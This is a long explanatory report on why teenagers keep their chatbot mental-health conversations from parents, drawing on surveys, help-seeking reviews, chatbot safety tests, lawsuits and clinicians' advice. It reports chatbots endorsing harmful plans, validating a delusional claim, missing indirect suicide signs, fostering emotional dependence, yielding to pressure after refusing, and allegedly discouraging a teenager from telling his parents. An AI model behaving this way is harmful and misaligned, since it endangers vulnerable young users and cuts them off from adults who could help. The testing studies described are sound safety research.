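A finding from Surgo Health gives the inference some indirect support. Young people were two to three times as likely to have used AI for mental health support if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they had not known that professional help was possible, according to The Jed Foundation. Those whose parents had not supported them before would have little reason to expect a better response to news about a chatbot. But the finding combines two groups, and it doesn't show whether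 the young people who used AI told their parents.

Parental disapproval cannot be the whole explanation. In RAND's survey, 72% of users had not told a friend either, though probably few feared losing their phones if they did.

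## Why young people keep it to themselves

McBain and colleagues asked users whether they had told anyone about the chatbot, but did not ask those who hadn't why. The reasons have to come from older research on why young people avoid counsellors and doctors, and from newer studies in which people explain why they took a problem to a chatbot instead of a person.

Neither kind of research is directly about why teenagers don't tell their parents. A girl may ask ChatGPT for advice at 4 a.m. because everyone she knows is asleep, but that doesn't explain why she says nothing about it in the morning. Some reasons explain both why she asked a chatbot and why she kept it to herself, such as not wanting her mother to worry.

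In their survey, McBain and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the user characteristics they tested and telling someone. Users aged 18 to 21 had 0.81 times the odds of having told anyone compared with those aged 12 to 14. Users who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had almost the same odds as those who had not (1.01). The confidence intervals are very wide (0.23 to 2.84 for the age comparison, which includes only 23 users aged 12 to 14), so the survey could easily have missed real differences. Still, the results don't suggest that keeping quiet is limited to younger teenagers or to those who had not recently talked to a physician.

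### Shame

*Perceived barriers and facilitators to mental health help-seeking in young people* (Gulliver, Griffiths and Christensen, 2010) reviewed 22 studies of what keeps people aged roughly 12 to 25 from getting help. Stigma came up in 10 of the 13 qualitative studies, more than any other barrier. Confidentiality and trust came second, in six. The two may be connected, since a young person who is ashamed of a problem has more to fear if a counsellor reveals it to family or friends.

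A larger review, *Why do children and adolescents (not) seek and access professional help* (Radez, Reardon and colleagues, 2020), also found that stigma or embarrassment was reported as a barrier to seeking help in 76% of its 53 studies. That is a percentage of studies, not of young people, so a survey could count towards it even if little more than 10% of its respondents named embarrassment as a barrier.

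Both reviews are about professional help, so they provide limited evidence about parents. In about a quarter of the studies that Radez and colleagues reviewed, young people avoided professionals partly because they would rather talk to family and friends. But *'Remember, You Are Not Alone'* found that adolescents with anxiety who posted on Reddit feared stigma or rejection from family and friends too.

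Chatbots avoid some of this embarrassment. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts in Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers, teenagers describe talking to AI as less embarrassing because it cannot form an opinion of them. One teenage girl asked a chatbot questions about her body for much the same reason, according to Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026). Hopelab, a youth mental health nonprofit, and the Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22.

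Young people may also be ashamed of having asked a chatbot, whatever the problem was. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had struggled with their mental health in the past year and had used AI for support. Younger participants reported more self-stigma, which the researchers count among the downsides of using AI this way. The correlation with age was −0.38, which is fairly strong for a survey of this kind. But the participants averaged 38 years old and none was under 18, so this is only weak evidence about teenagers.

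Shame about using a chatbot could help explain why most users in RAND's survey had not told a friend either. Some of Hopelab's interviewees were adamantly opposed to using AI for emotional support, and a teenager whose friends share that view might well not tell them.

### Worrying parents, angering them or losing the phone

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62.4% of participants said they turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person. This was the most common reason, given by about twice as many participants as said that professional help was unaffordable (30.7%). Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so at least 22% had someone they trusted but still did not want to be a burden.

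In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI during a mental health crisis, 26% did not want to burden another person. Several of Hopelab's interviewees said the same. One had been confiding in a friend about trouble with a partner. When the friend went through a break-up and could not bear to hear about conflict, the interviewee went to a chatbot "out of respect for them".

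Fear of being a burden was a minor theme in the older research, appearing in only two of the 13 qualitative studies that Gulliver and colleagues reviewed. This is probably because those studies were about seeking help from professionals, whose job is to listen to other people's problems. Teenagers are more likely to worry about burdening a mother who is already stressed, so the newer studies are probably a better guide to why they don't tell their parents.

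There is less evidence about fear of a parent's anger. Radez and colleagues grouped it with other feared consequences, such as losing status among friends or being taken away from one's parents. These consequences came up in 29% of the qualitative studies and 13% of the quantitative ones. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 adolescents aged 14 to 18 who had recently injured themselves. Reactions from parents, clinicians or other adults had made many of them feel more stigmatised, which made them hesitant to tell anyone else. Of the nine currently in therapy, only six said they had told their therapist about the self-injury.

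The evidence is weakest for the idea that teenagers keep quiet because they fear losing the phone or the app. *What are the barriers, facilitators and interventions targeting help-seeking behaviours*, a review of 54 studies, lists "fear of coercion" among the barriers that 11- to 15-year-olds reported in one Canadian survey, but that presumably means fear of being forced into treatment. Most parents with an opinion dislike the idea of chatbots for emotional support, so a teenager could reasonably expect a ban. But if this fear were the main reason for keeping quiet, young adults should be more open than 13-year-olds, because few parents can confiscate a 20-year-old's phone. RAND's survey did not find this difference, though it had too few users to rule it out.

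### Coping alone, and problems too small to mention

In 39% of the studies that Radez and colleagues reviewed, young people said they would rather cope on their own. Nearly all the studies of young people who had symptoms of depression or had harmed themselves reported this, so the wish to manage alone is common among those who most need help. In one Australian survey that Gulliver and colleagues cite, 45% of students gave this wish as a reason for not seeing a school counsellor.

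One of Hopelab's interviewees, a young woman who takes her mental health problems to AI, said that "some things are best dealt with on your own". A chatbot suits someone who thinks this way, because asking it for advice can feel like handling the problem alone, while telling friends would mean involving other people.

Others don't expect the people around them to be much help. A teenage boy told Hopelab that his father's only advice before a stressful soccer game was to focus, while a chatbot suggested ways to calm down. A teenage girl, who like him didn't sound afraid or ashamed, called her parents' advice "a quick Band-Aid".

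Young people may also think their problem is too small to mention. In 35% of the studies in Radez and colleagues' review, young people doubted that their problem was serious enough for help, or expected it to go away. Of the adults Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 27.7% had thought their concern wasn't serious enough for a professional. A problem can be too small for a psychologist but still worth mentioning to a parent, so these figures don't show how often teenagers keep problems from their parents for this reason.

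RAND's data support this explanation somewhat better. Of the users, 57.2% chose the answer "hardly ever", meaning less than once a month, and many of them probably saw nothing worth mentioning. If so, frequent users should have been more likely to tell someone, but the published results do not show whether they were.

The best guess, therefore, is that most occasional users, including the girl who quarrelled with her friend, don't tell their parents because the matter seems trivial or because they want ordinary privacy. For young people in serious distress, there is much more evidence that shame, the fear of being a burden and the wish to cope alone keep them quiet.

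### Talking when nobody is listening

*It's Only a Computer* (2014) tested whether people open up more when they think they are talking to a machine. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, and each had a spoken interview with an animated woman on a screen. She began with easy questions, such as where they were from, and moved on to symptoms.

The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that a computer controlled the interviewer. They told the others that a person in another room could see and hear them and was controlling the interviewer. Separately, they varied who was really in control, so some people who thought they were talking to a computer were talking to a human operator, and vice versa. This let them separate the effect of what people believed from the effect of who was actually in control.

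The researchers dropped sessions that had gone wrong and participants who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who controlled the interviewer. That left 154 people, 77 in each group. Those who believed a computer was in control were less afraid of being judged (16.5 on the scale, compared with 18.6) and made less effort to look good. Who was actually in control made no difference to either result.

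*Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) reports that participants who thought they were alone with a computer also showed more intense sadness on their faces. A participant who believed people were listening said afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

The effect was real but modest. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. Excluding more than a third of the participants after assigning them to groups also weakens the experiment. And the imagined listener was a stranger, whereas a teenager choosing between ChatGPT and her mother loves her mother and will see her again. That could make her either more or less willing to talk.

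Some of the same researchers later tested a virtual interviewer with soldiers who had just returned from Afghanistan. The soldiers reported more symptoms to it than on either the military's official health form or an anonymous version of that form (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*). In a second, larger group, the difference from the anonymous form fell just short of statistical significance.

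Evidence about today's chatbots comes mostly from users' own accounts, and it agrees with the experiment. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 33% had turned to AI because they feared that the people they might have talked to would judge them. A 22-year-old in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* vents to ChatGPT when she is depressed or suicidal because she doesn't want to worry anyone or be judged. But these studies did not randomly assign teenagers to confide in a chatbot or a parent, so they cannot show how much more teenagers tell the chatbot.

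The result of the 2014 experiment depended on whether people believed they were unobserved, and young people can be wrong about whether their chats are private. One of Hopelab's interviewees felt safe because "you can just delete a ChatGPT log". Hopelab points out that chatbot companies can suffer data breaches and have their own reasons to use what people tell them.

Desmond Patton, who studies young people's digital lives at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Scary Mommy's *1 In 5 Teens Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health Advice* that adults should look at "where young people feel safe enough to be honest". He does not think teenagers have stopped wanting human connection. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Answers*, he calls their use of chatbots for mental health advice a story about "access, trust, and unmet need".

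Most of the evidence on shame and burden fits Patton's reading, but that reading fits less well with the teenagers who had little to confess. Parents may also be limited in what they can do about the secrecy, since participants in the experiment felt safer because they thought no person was there.

### Whose business it is

A teenager can also keep something private because she thinks it is her own business, not because she is afraid or ashamed. Judith Smetana, a developmental psychologist at the University of Rochester, has spent decades studying which matters adolescents and parents consider the adolescent's own business.

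Smetana sorts family disagreements by the kind of reason people give for a rule. Moral matters involve harm or unfairness to others, such as hitting a brother. Conventional matters involve shared customs, such as table manners. Prudential matters concern the teenager's own health and safety, such as drinking or smoking. Personal matters, such as clothes, music, a diary or the choice of friends, mainly affect the teenager. Adolescents generally accept that parents may make rules about the first three, but increasingly see personal matters as their own to decide.

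In a 2006 study of 276 teenagers and their parents, Smetana and her colleagues asked what teenagers ought to tell their parents. Both groups thought the obligation was strongest for matters of health and safety and weakest for personal matters, but parents thought teenagers should tell them more than the teenagers thought they should. Mothers also overestimated how much their daughters told them.

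Many disputes arise because parent and child classify the same thing differently. The girl in the example considers a quarrel with her best friend personal, and what she typed about it much like a diary entry. Her mother may be thinking of news stories about chatbots and suicide, and so see the chatbot conversation as a question of safety. Both could accept Smetana's categories and still disagree about whether the girl should have told her mother.

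The study came out 16 years before ChatGPT, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. If the inference is right, some of the silence is a normal part of growing up. It also suggests that teenagers would more readily accept a duty to tell their parents about a chatbot conversation concerning self-harm than about one concerning a friend.

### The case for leaving some of it private

Teenagers often need support at the age when they want more independence from their parents. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, argues that a chatbot seems to satisfy both needs, because teenagers can get support without asking permission or first telling another person about the problem. Independence matters for other kinds of help too. In a quarter of the studies in Radez and colleagues' review, young people were more willing to seek help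 when the decision felt like their own than when it felt like their parents' or teachers'.

Adults already accept a good deal of privacy when young people seek help. A school counsellor does not normally tell parents everything a student says. In Hetter's interview *For better or worse, young people are turning to AI chatbots*, the physician Leana Wen recommends the American crisis line 988, which is free, confidential and open day and night. If a 16-year-old may call 988 without telling her father, it seems odd to insist that she tell him about a much milder conversation with ChatGPT.

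The case for privacy is strongest for teenagers whose homes are hostile or unsafe. One person in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* turned to AI because they had not come out and lived in what they called a homophobic area. The psychologist Megan Ice told the Child Mind Institute that chatbots can let teenagers explore identities they might not feel safe exploring elsewhere. *Use of generative AI for health among urban youth in Pakistan* describes young people turning to ChatGPT with late-night anxiety and questions about identity. They face stigma and family surveillance, and confidential services are scarce. A rule that parents must always know would put some of these young people at risk, and they would be the most likely to break it.

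Crisis lines and counsellors let teenagers talk to a trained person, which a chatbot does not. A counsellor who promises confidentiality can still break that promise if they judge that a student is in danger. Dave Anderson, a psychologist at the Child Mind Institute, says that chatbots do not assess risk as a therapist does or make sure that someone is getting support. Some teenagers in *What Parents Can See* point out that therapy-like conversations with AI lack clinical confidentiality. In *Adolescents' Perspectives on Uptake, Engagement, and Implementation*, adolescents interviewed about a planned digital mental health programme consistently preferred access to a real professional over AI.

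Chatbots often recommend professional help. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89.1% of the adults had seen an AI suggest professional or crisis support, but the researchers found no detectable link between these suggestions and contacting a professional.

This reply is convincing for suicidal thoughts but much less so for a quarrel, which does not call for a trained person. It also supports telling some capable adult more than it supports telling a parent in particular. Patton's list of people a teenager might turn to includes a coach, an aunt and an older cousin as well as parents and therapists.

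Ramirez and colleagues did not require parental consent for their interviews, because doing so would have excluded the many adolescents who injure themselves and have not told their parents. Instead, each participant named a trusted adult, and the researchers explained in advance what would lead them to call that person. When one 18-year-old mentioned recent suicidal thoughts, the interviewer, a licensed clinical social worker, assessed the risk during the conversation and judged it to be low. They made a safety plan together, and nobody had to call the trusted adult.

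## What can go wrong when no adult knows

A mother who hears what a chatbot told her daughter can disagree with it, ask how long her daughter has felt this way, or call a doctor. If the daughter tells nobody, no adult can do any of this. That matters only if the chatbot's reply was wrong or inadequate and an adult would have done better. Researchers have often tested chatbots' replies, usually by posing as teenagers, but they have hardly studied whether it makes a difference when an adult knows.

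### Wrong advice that nobody corrects

The quality of the advice depends heavily on the kind of chatbot. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general-purpose ones. A researcher posed as a teenager and raised suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use in separate conversations. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 25 of the 30 general-purpose responses appropriate (83.3%), compared with 10 of the 45 from companions (22.2%). The general-purpose chatbots recognised that the teenager needed further help in 90% of conversations, and the companions in 40%.

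Each chatbot had only one conversation about each problem, so the study is better evidence about the difference between the two kinds of chatbot than about any single product. The researchers finished by July 2025, and the models behind the biggest chatbots have changed since.

Even the general-purpose chatbots gave inadequate responses one time in six. If a chatbot wrongly tells a 16-year-old that he can stop taking his antidepressant, a parent or doctor who knows about the advice can correct it before he acts on it. If nobody else knows, he has to notice the mistake himself.

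Some testers got much worse results. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of such tests, describes one in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time. Campaigners looking for failures will probably find more than a typical teenager would, but a teenager in distress may also keep asking.

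*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, another review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 47.1% reported at least one chatbot-related harm and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Just over 60% of those surveyed used chatbots. If the 14.7% is a share of everyone surveyed, nearly a quarter of users reported such encouragement, which is hard to reconcile with how well general-purpose chatbots did in Brewster's test. Some respondents may have been thinking of companion chatbots or dark role play, and some may not have answered seriously. The figure is a reason for further research, but it is a poor estimate of how often chatbots encourage self-harm.

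For many users, bad advice does little harm. If ChatGPT gives bad advice to a girl who has quarrelled with her friend, she may send a clumsy text and the quarrel may last another week.

### Agreement with a harmful idea

A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user is most harmful when the user is badly mistaken. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and, as each one, asked ten chatbots to approve two bad ideas. The ten included ChatGPT, Gemini, two companion bots, two Character.AI characters and several therapy apps. Clark reports that the chatbots supported the idea in 19 of 60 cases (32%), although the paper's tables add up to 20.

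Nine of the ten chatbots Clark tested supported a fictional depressed 15-year-old's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Four supported a fictional boy with mania who wanted to drop out of school, and three supported a fictional 14-year-old who was considering a date with a 24-year-old teacher. None supported trying cocaine. All ten reacted at once to explicit mentions of suicide, but three supported the depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", which Clark meant as a euphemism for suicide. Those three may not have recognized the euphemism.

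ChatGPT and Gemini each supported one of the six ideas, while a companion chatbot called Nomi supported five. Clark pressed the chatbots for a clear answer and praised them for being supportive, which probably made them more likely to agree. But a teenager who badly wants approval might do the same.

Parents would notice a daughter who stayed in her room for a month. They might not know that a chatbot had called the plan "mature" and "bold", and so might not understand why she was so sure of it. (Some of the chatbots offered to write her parents a letter defending the plan, in which case they might have found out.)

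In November 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab published a broader assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. It covers 13 mental health conditions and four chatbots: ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Meta AI running on Llama 4. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that the tests took four months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models they had in the test. Claude had no protections for teenagers because Anthropic's terms require users to be adults.

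In one conversation, a tester showing signs of psychosis told Gemini that a tool let her see the future and sent messages only to her. Gemini called this "truly remarkable". Most parents would be alarmed to hear the same claim from their daughter. The assessment quotes several similar exchanges but gives no failure rates for its main findings, so they don't show how common such replies were.

False beliefs can also grow slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbot safety, reports that many clinicians have seen a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A teenager is unlikely to notice this happening to them, but a parent who sees them every day might, particularly if the parent knows that they are talking to a chatbot and what they discuss with it.

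*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a teenager argues with a chatbot. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which is based on 106 scenarios involving 13- to 17-year-olds. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and an AI judge marked the chatbots' replies against 22 safety criteria. At a decisive point, such as a chatbot's refusal, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, who might accept the refusal in one copy and plead in another.

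Pushing back raised failures on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points, and did so for more than 80% of the chatbots.

Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria. When the researchers added an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety, the chatbots failed 24.9%. Neither figure is the chance that a conversation harms a teenager, because a chatbot could fail a criterion by leaving out a question that a clinician would have asked, and the scenarios include many more emergencies than ordinary use presumably does. Mock and colleagues also tested the models directly rather than through the apps that teenagers use, which may have their own safeguards.

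### A crisis that only the chatbot sees

Chatbots have become much better at responding to plain statements about suicide. In Common Sense Media's assessment, all four chatbots tested generally responded to a single explicit message by expressing concern, offering crisis resources and encouraging the user to contact a trusted adult.

The chatbots did worse when testers hinted at a problem or revealed it gradually, as teenagers often do. Meta AI recognised a possible eating disorder, but dropped the subject once the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better at connecting scattered signs. When a tester described a string of impulsive decisions, it kept urging her to talk to a counsellor or her parents, even when she played the decisions down. But in another conversation, Claude treated possible signs of an eating disorder as a digestive problem.

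Newer models still have this weakness. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the conversations that included them, whether or not the chatbots had been told the user's age. For self-harm, the failure rate stayed close to 75%.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that adds protections to accounts the company knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's research lab, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested ChatGPT a few weeks before the launch and again afterward, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT in the new mode missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that were needed and fell short of the lab's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms.

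The lab rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, a year after Common Sense Media (2025) rated it "High Risk". The new rating also reflects other matters, such as how well parental alerts work, so it doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT's replies in a crisis got worse. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, says in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that answers in crisis situations are generally shorter now and have "better substance". OpenAI told NPR that it had serious concerns about the lab's methods, especially for testing the alerts.

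Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13. If knowing the user's age helps as much as Mock and colleagues found, a 14-year-old who lies about her age to keep her parents out of it also loses some of the protection the chatbot gives teenagers.

A small share of chatbot conversations are about suicide, but there are many of them. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users worldwide, of all ages, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this is more than 1.35 million people.

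Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. In the autumn of 2024 she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She had not told her parents, her best friend or her therapist how bad things were, and the therapist did not know she was suicidal.

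Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had mostly used the chatbot for recipes and job applications, but she had also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry and told it about her suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and recommended the 988 crisis line. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says it did not assess how likely she was to act on her thoughts. It also fulfilled one request it had rightly refused twice. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, says ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist.

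Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, "and she might be alive today". That is possible, but nobody can know. Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of being unwell, and people with no chatbot to talk to also hide suicidal thoughts out of shame. Her parents knew she was depressed and were doing a great deal to help, but they did not know how much danger she was in. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds in difficult moments.

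### A chatbot that advises against telling

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and dissuaded him from telling them what he was thinking. If that is right, the chatbot was one of the reasons his parents did not know about those thoughts.

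The Raines accuse OpenAI of wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They also argue that the company could have blocked these conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day they sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. It wrote that its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

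A San Francisco judge agreed in early 2026 to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. In August 2026 another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the coordinated cases for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The litigation was therefore still at an early stage a year after the Raines sued, and their claims remained allegations.

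*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 more lawsuits in a single week of October, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026) says a suit it filed that month concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often chatbots discourage teenagers from telling their parents, because families sue over the worst outcomes.

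The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* lists advice on hiding symptoms from parents among the harmful responses that AI tools have given teenagers, but it does not estimate how often this happens. In most of the tests, however, general-purpose chatbots usually recommended talking to an adult when they recognised a serious problem. ChatGPT-5 did this partly because it took the user's age into account.

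Chatbots more often fail by not mentioning adults at all. In Clark's test, six of the ten chatbots never suggested that a 14-year-old boy tell an adult that a teacher had asked him out. All ten suggested telling an adult when the same boy said enemies at school were threatening him.

A chatbot that is good company can also make it easier for a teenager not to talk to anyone else. When the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me." Mock and colleagues found that over 90% of chatbots encouraged emotional dependence more often after the simulated teenager turned down outside help. The teenagers who most needed encouragement to talk to other people were therefore less likely to get it. The problem seems fixable, since giving the chatbots the user's age and a warning against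 encouraging dependence cut these failures from 54% to 15%.

### Delay in getting care

A chatbot that never gives a bad answer might still do harm by delaying other help. Common Sense Media argues that teenagers who feel better after a chat may think they are handling the problem, and wait longer to tell a parent or doctor while their symptoms get worse. The physician Leana Wen makes the same argument in Hetter's interview, adding that the delay may not matter for everyday frustrations but matters a lot for serious depression or suicidal thoughts.

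Teenagers could plausibly come to harm when no adult knows they are asking a chatbot for mental health advice, but the evidence for this is thin. Common Sense Media's assessment did not measure what happened to teenagers' mental health or whether they followed advice to seek help. RAND found that young people who used chatbots were more likely to have talked with a physician recently, which makes it unlikely that chatbots generally keep young people away from doctors.

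RAND's figures imply that very roughly seven in ten users had not talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months. Many had no need to. Others may have been seriously depressed, but the survey data can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

National treatment figures do not show an obvious effect of chatbot use on whether depressed teenagers get care. The share who went untreated rose only slightly between 2023 and 2025, while chatbot use grew quickly. If chatbots were keeping a large share of depressed teenagers from care, the rise would probably have been bigger. But a delay of a few months might not show up in an annual figure, and other changes in access to care could have hidden an effect.

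Whether a chatbot delays care depends on what the teenager would have done without it. A 15-year-old whose parents would have taken her to a doctor within a week has a lot to lose by confiding in ChatGPT instead of them. A teenager who would have told nobody, or who lives in a county with no clinicians, has less to lose and may get a useful suggestion.

It is just as hard to show that secrecy itself makes things worse. Researchers would have to follow young people who were equally unwell at the start and compare those who told an adult about the chatbot with those who did not. None of these surveys and tests did that. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because those who tell an adult probably have more approachable parents, which is good for their mental health anyway.

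Reliance on chatbots can also result from distress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. In *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2025), the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi thinks that chatbots are more likely to make things worse for teenagers who are already lonely or isolated. If both are right, not telling an adult is most worrying when a teenager was already struggling before using a chatbot.

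### Evidence of benefit

The high helpfulness ratings in RAND's survey do not show that the advice improved anyone's mental health, but they are not evidence of harm either. For someone who wanted to calm down before an exam, feeling helped may be most of what matters.

Wen sees possible uses for chatbots, such as learning relaxation techniques, preparing questions for a therapist and practising a difficult conversation. A teenager could practise telling her parents she is depressed, in which case the secret chat would lead to disclosure. Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support, but it found that chatbots could explain mental health conditions and treatments accurately. Its medical experts rated ChatGPT-5's specific, personal advice as quite helpful.

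The best clinical evidence comes from Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that teenagers cannot use because it is available only in research studies. According to *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (Hughes, 2026), it was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. Those results provide little evidence about ChatGPT. Therabot's developers could not say whether it would ever reach the market.

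Apps built for therapy can also be unsafe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 test exchanges with five therapy apps, which were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots. Wysa, one of the most popular, missed signs of psychiatric emergencies. Two others, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests without warning users or directing them to other care.

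The remaining two, Alongside and Sonar, did much better. Schools provide both apps, and trained people support them. When testers simulated a crisis on each app, a trained person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. This shows that the apps can respond quickly, but not that students are better off for using them. A student who uses either app also cannot count on keeping a crisis from her parents, so some students may prefer to ask ChatGPT.

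## What clinicians told parents and each other to do

Parents whose teenager uses ChatGPT will usually have to ask to find out what the conversations are about. In KSL's report of 14 September 2026, the psychiatrist Todd Thatcher advised Utah parents to resist the urge to confront their teenager at once or warn them about technology. "The last thing you want to do is lecture," he said, calling the talk with their teenager "a time to connect" and "a time to learn".

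He recommended asking questions and listening. Parents could begin by mentioning the survey at the dinner table and asking children what their friends are doing. According to KSL's summary, he also advised parents to emphasise human connection, which presumably means reminding teenagers that they have people to turn to.

### Asking about friends or asking outright

Asking about friends lets a teenager discuss chatbots without admitting to using one. The girl who quarrelled with her best friend could say that half her class asks ChatGPT about this sort of thing, see how her mother reacts, and then decide whether to mention her own conversation. But her mother may learn only about other teenagers' use of chatbots.

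The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots*, updated on 19 June 2026, advises paediatricians to give parents a few "low-stakes" conversation openers. One is about how friends use AI. Others are "Can you show me how it works?" and "How does it make you feel?"

Moore and colleagues, two psychologists and a child psychiatrist at UMass Chan Medical School, tell parents to assume that a teenager uses chatbots, because most do. "Do you talk to chatbots?" can sound like an accusation, and a teenager can end the conversation by saying no. They would instead ask, "When you use chatbots like ChatGPT, what do you talk about?" They would then ask whether anything has felt uncomfortable or confusing, and how the teenager uses chatbots when upset.

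Judging by Pew's survey, the assumption that a teenager uses chatbots will be wrong about one time in three. This hardly matters, since a teenager who has never used one can say so. The question about being upset assumes a much less common use, so a parent who asks it should be ready to believe a teenager who says "I don't".

Scott Kollins, a psychologist at the online safety company Aura, told Chatterjee that parents need to talk with their teenagers about chatbots often. When he hears of a new chatbot at work, he asks his own two teenagers whether they know it. Aura found young people using 88 different AI platforms, so a parent who asks only about ChatGPT could miss another one their child uses.

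### Trying a chatbot together

Leana Wen, the physician Hetter interviewed, also recommends that parents ask open-ended questions and be curious. She compares this to what many families have already learned to do about social media. She suggests that parents and children ask a chatbot a question together, ask a different chatbot the same question, and check the answers.

William Leever, a psychologist at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, uses the term "co-prompting" for sitting down with a child to use AI. According to NBC Palm Springs' *New JAMA Pediatrics Study Reveals One in Five Teens Use AI Chatbots*, he wants parents to help interpret the answers, so that children learn to verify them and to recognise when they need a professional.

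Leever also works with the Kids Mental Health Foundation. Its *What Parents Should Know About AI and Kids' Mental Health* gives parents two questions to ask while using a chatbot with a child: "Does this answer sound right?" and "What might be missing from this response?" It also suggests showing children how readily the chatbot agrees with them.

A mother and daughter could test whether ChatGPT sides with whoever is asking by describing the same quarrel to it from both sides. In one chat, they could write as a girl whose friend ignored her messages all evening, and ask who was in the wrong. In a new chat, they could write as the friend, who was tired and wanted to be left alone. If the chatbot sympathises with each girl in turn, the daughter will have seen sycophancy for herself, which will probably persuade her more than hearing about it from her mother.

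Comparing chatbots, as Wen suggests, catches factual mistakes better than bad judgement. If two chatbots disagree about whether it is safe to stop a medicine suddenly, at least one is wrong, and the family knows to call a doctor. But in Clark's test, nine of ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, so a second chatbot would almost certainly have supported it too.

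Parents who use a chatbot with their teenager also learn little about what the teenager asks it alone, because few 15-year-olds will type what they really think of their best friend while their mother watches.

### Two openings, side by side

The following two conversations are invented. In both, the mother of the girl with the quarrel has just read about the survey.

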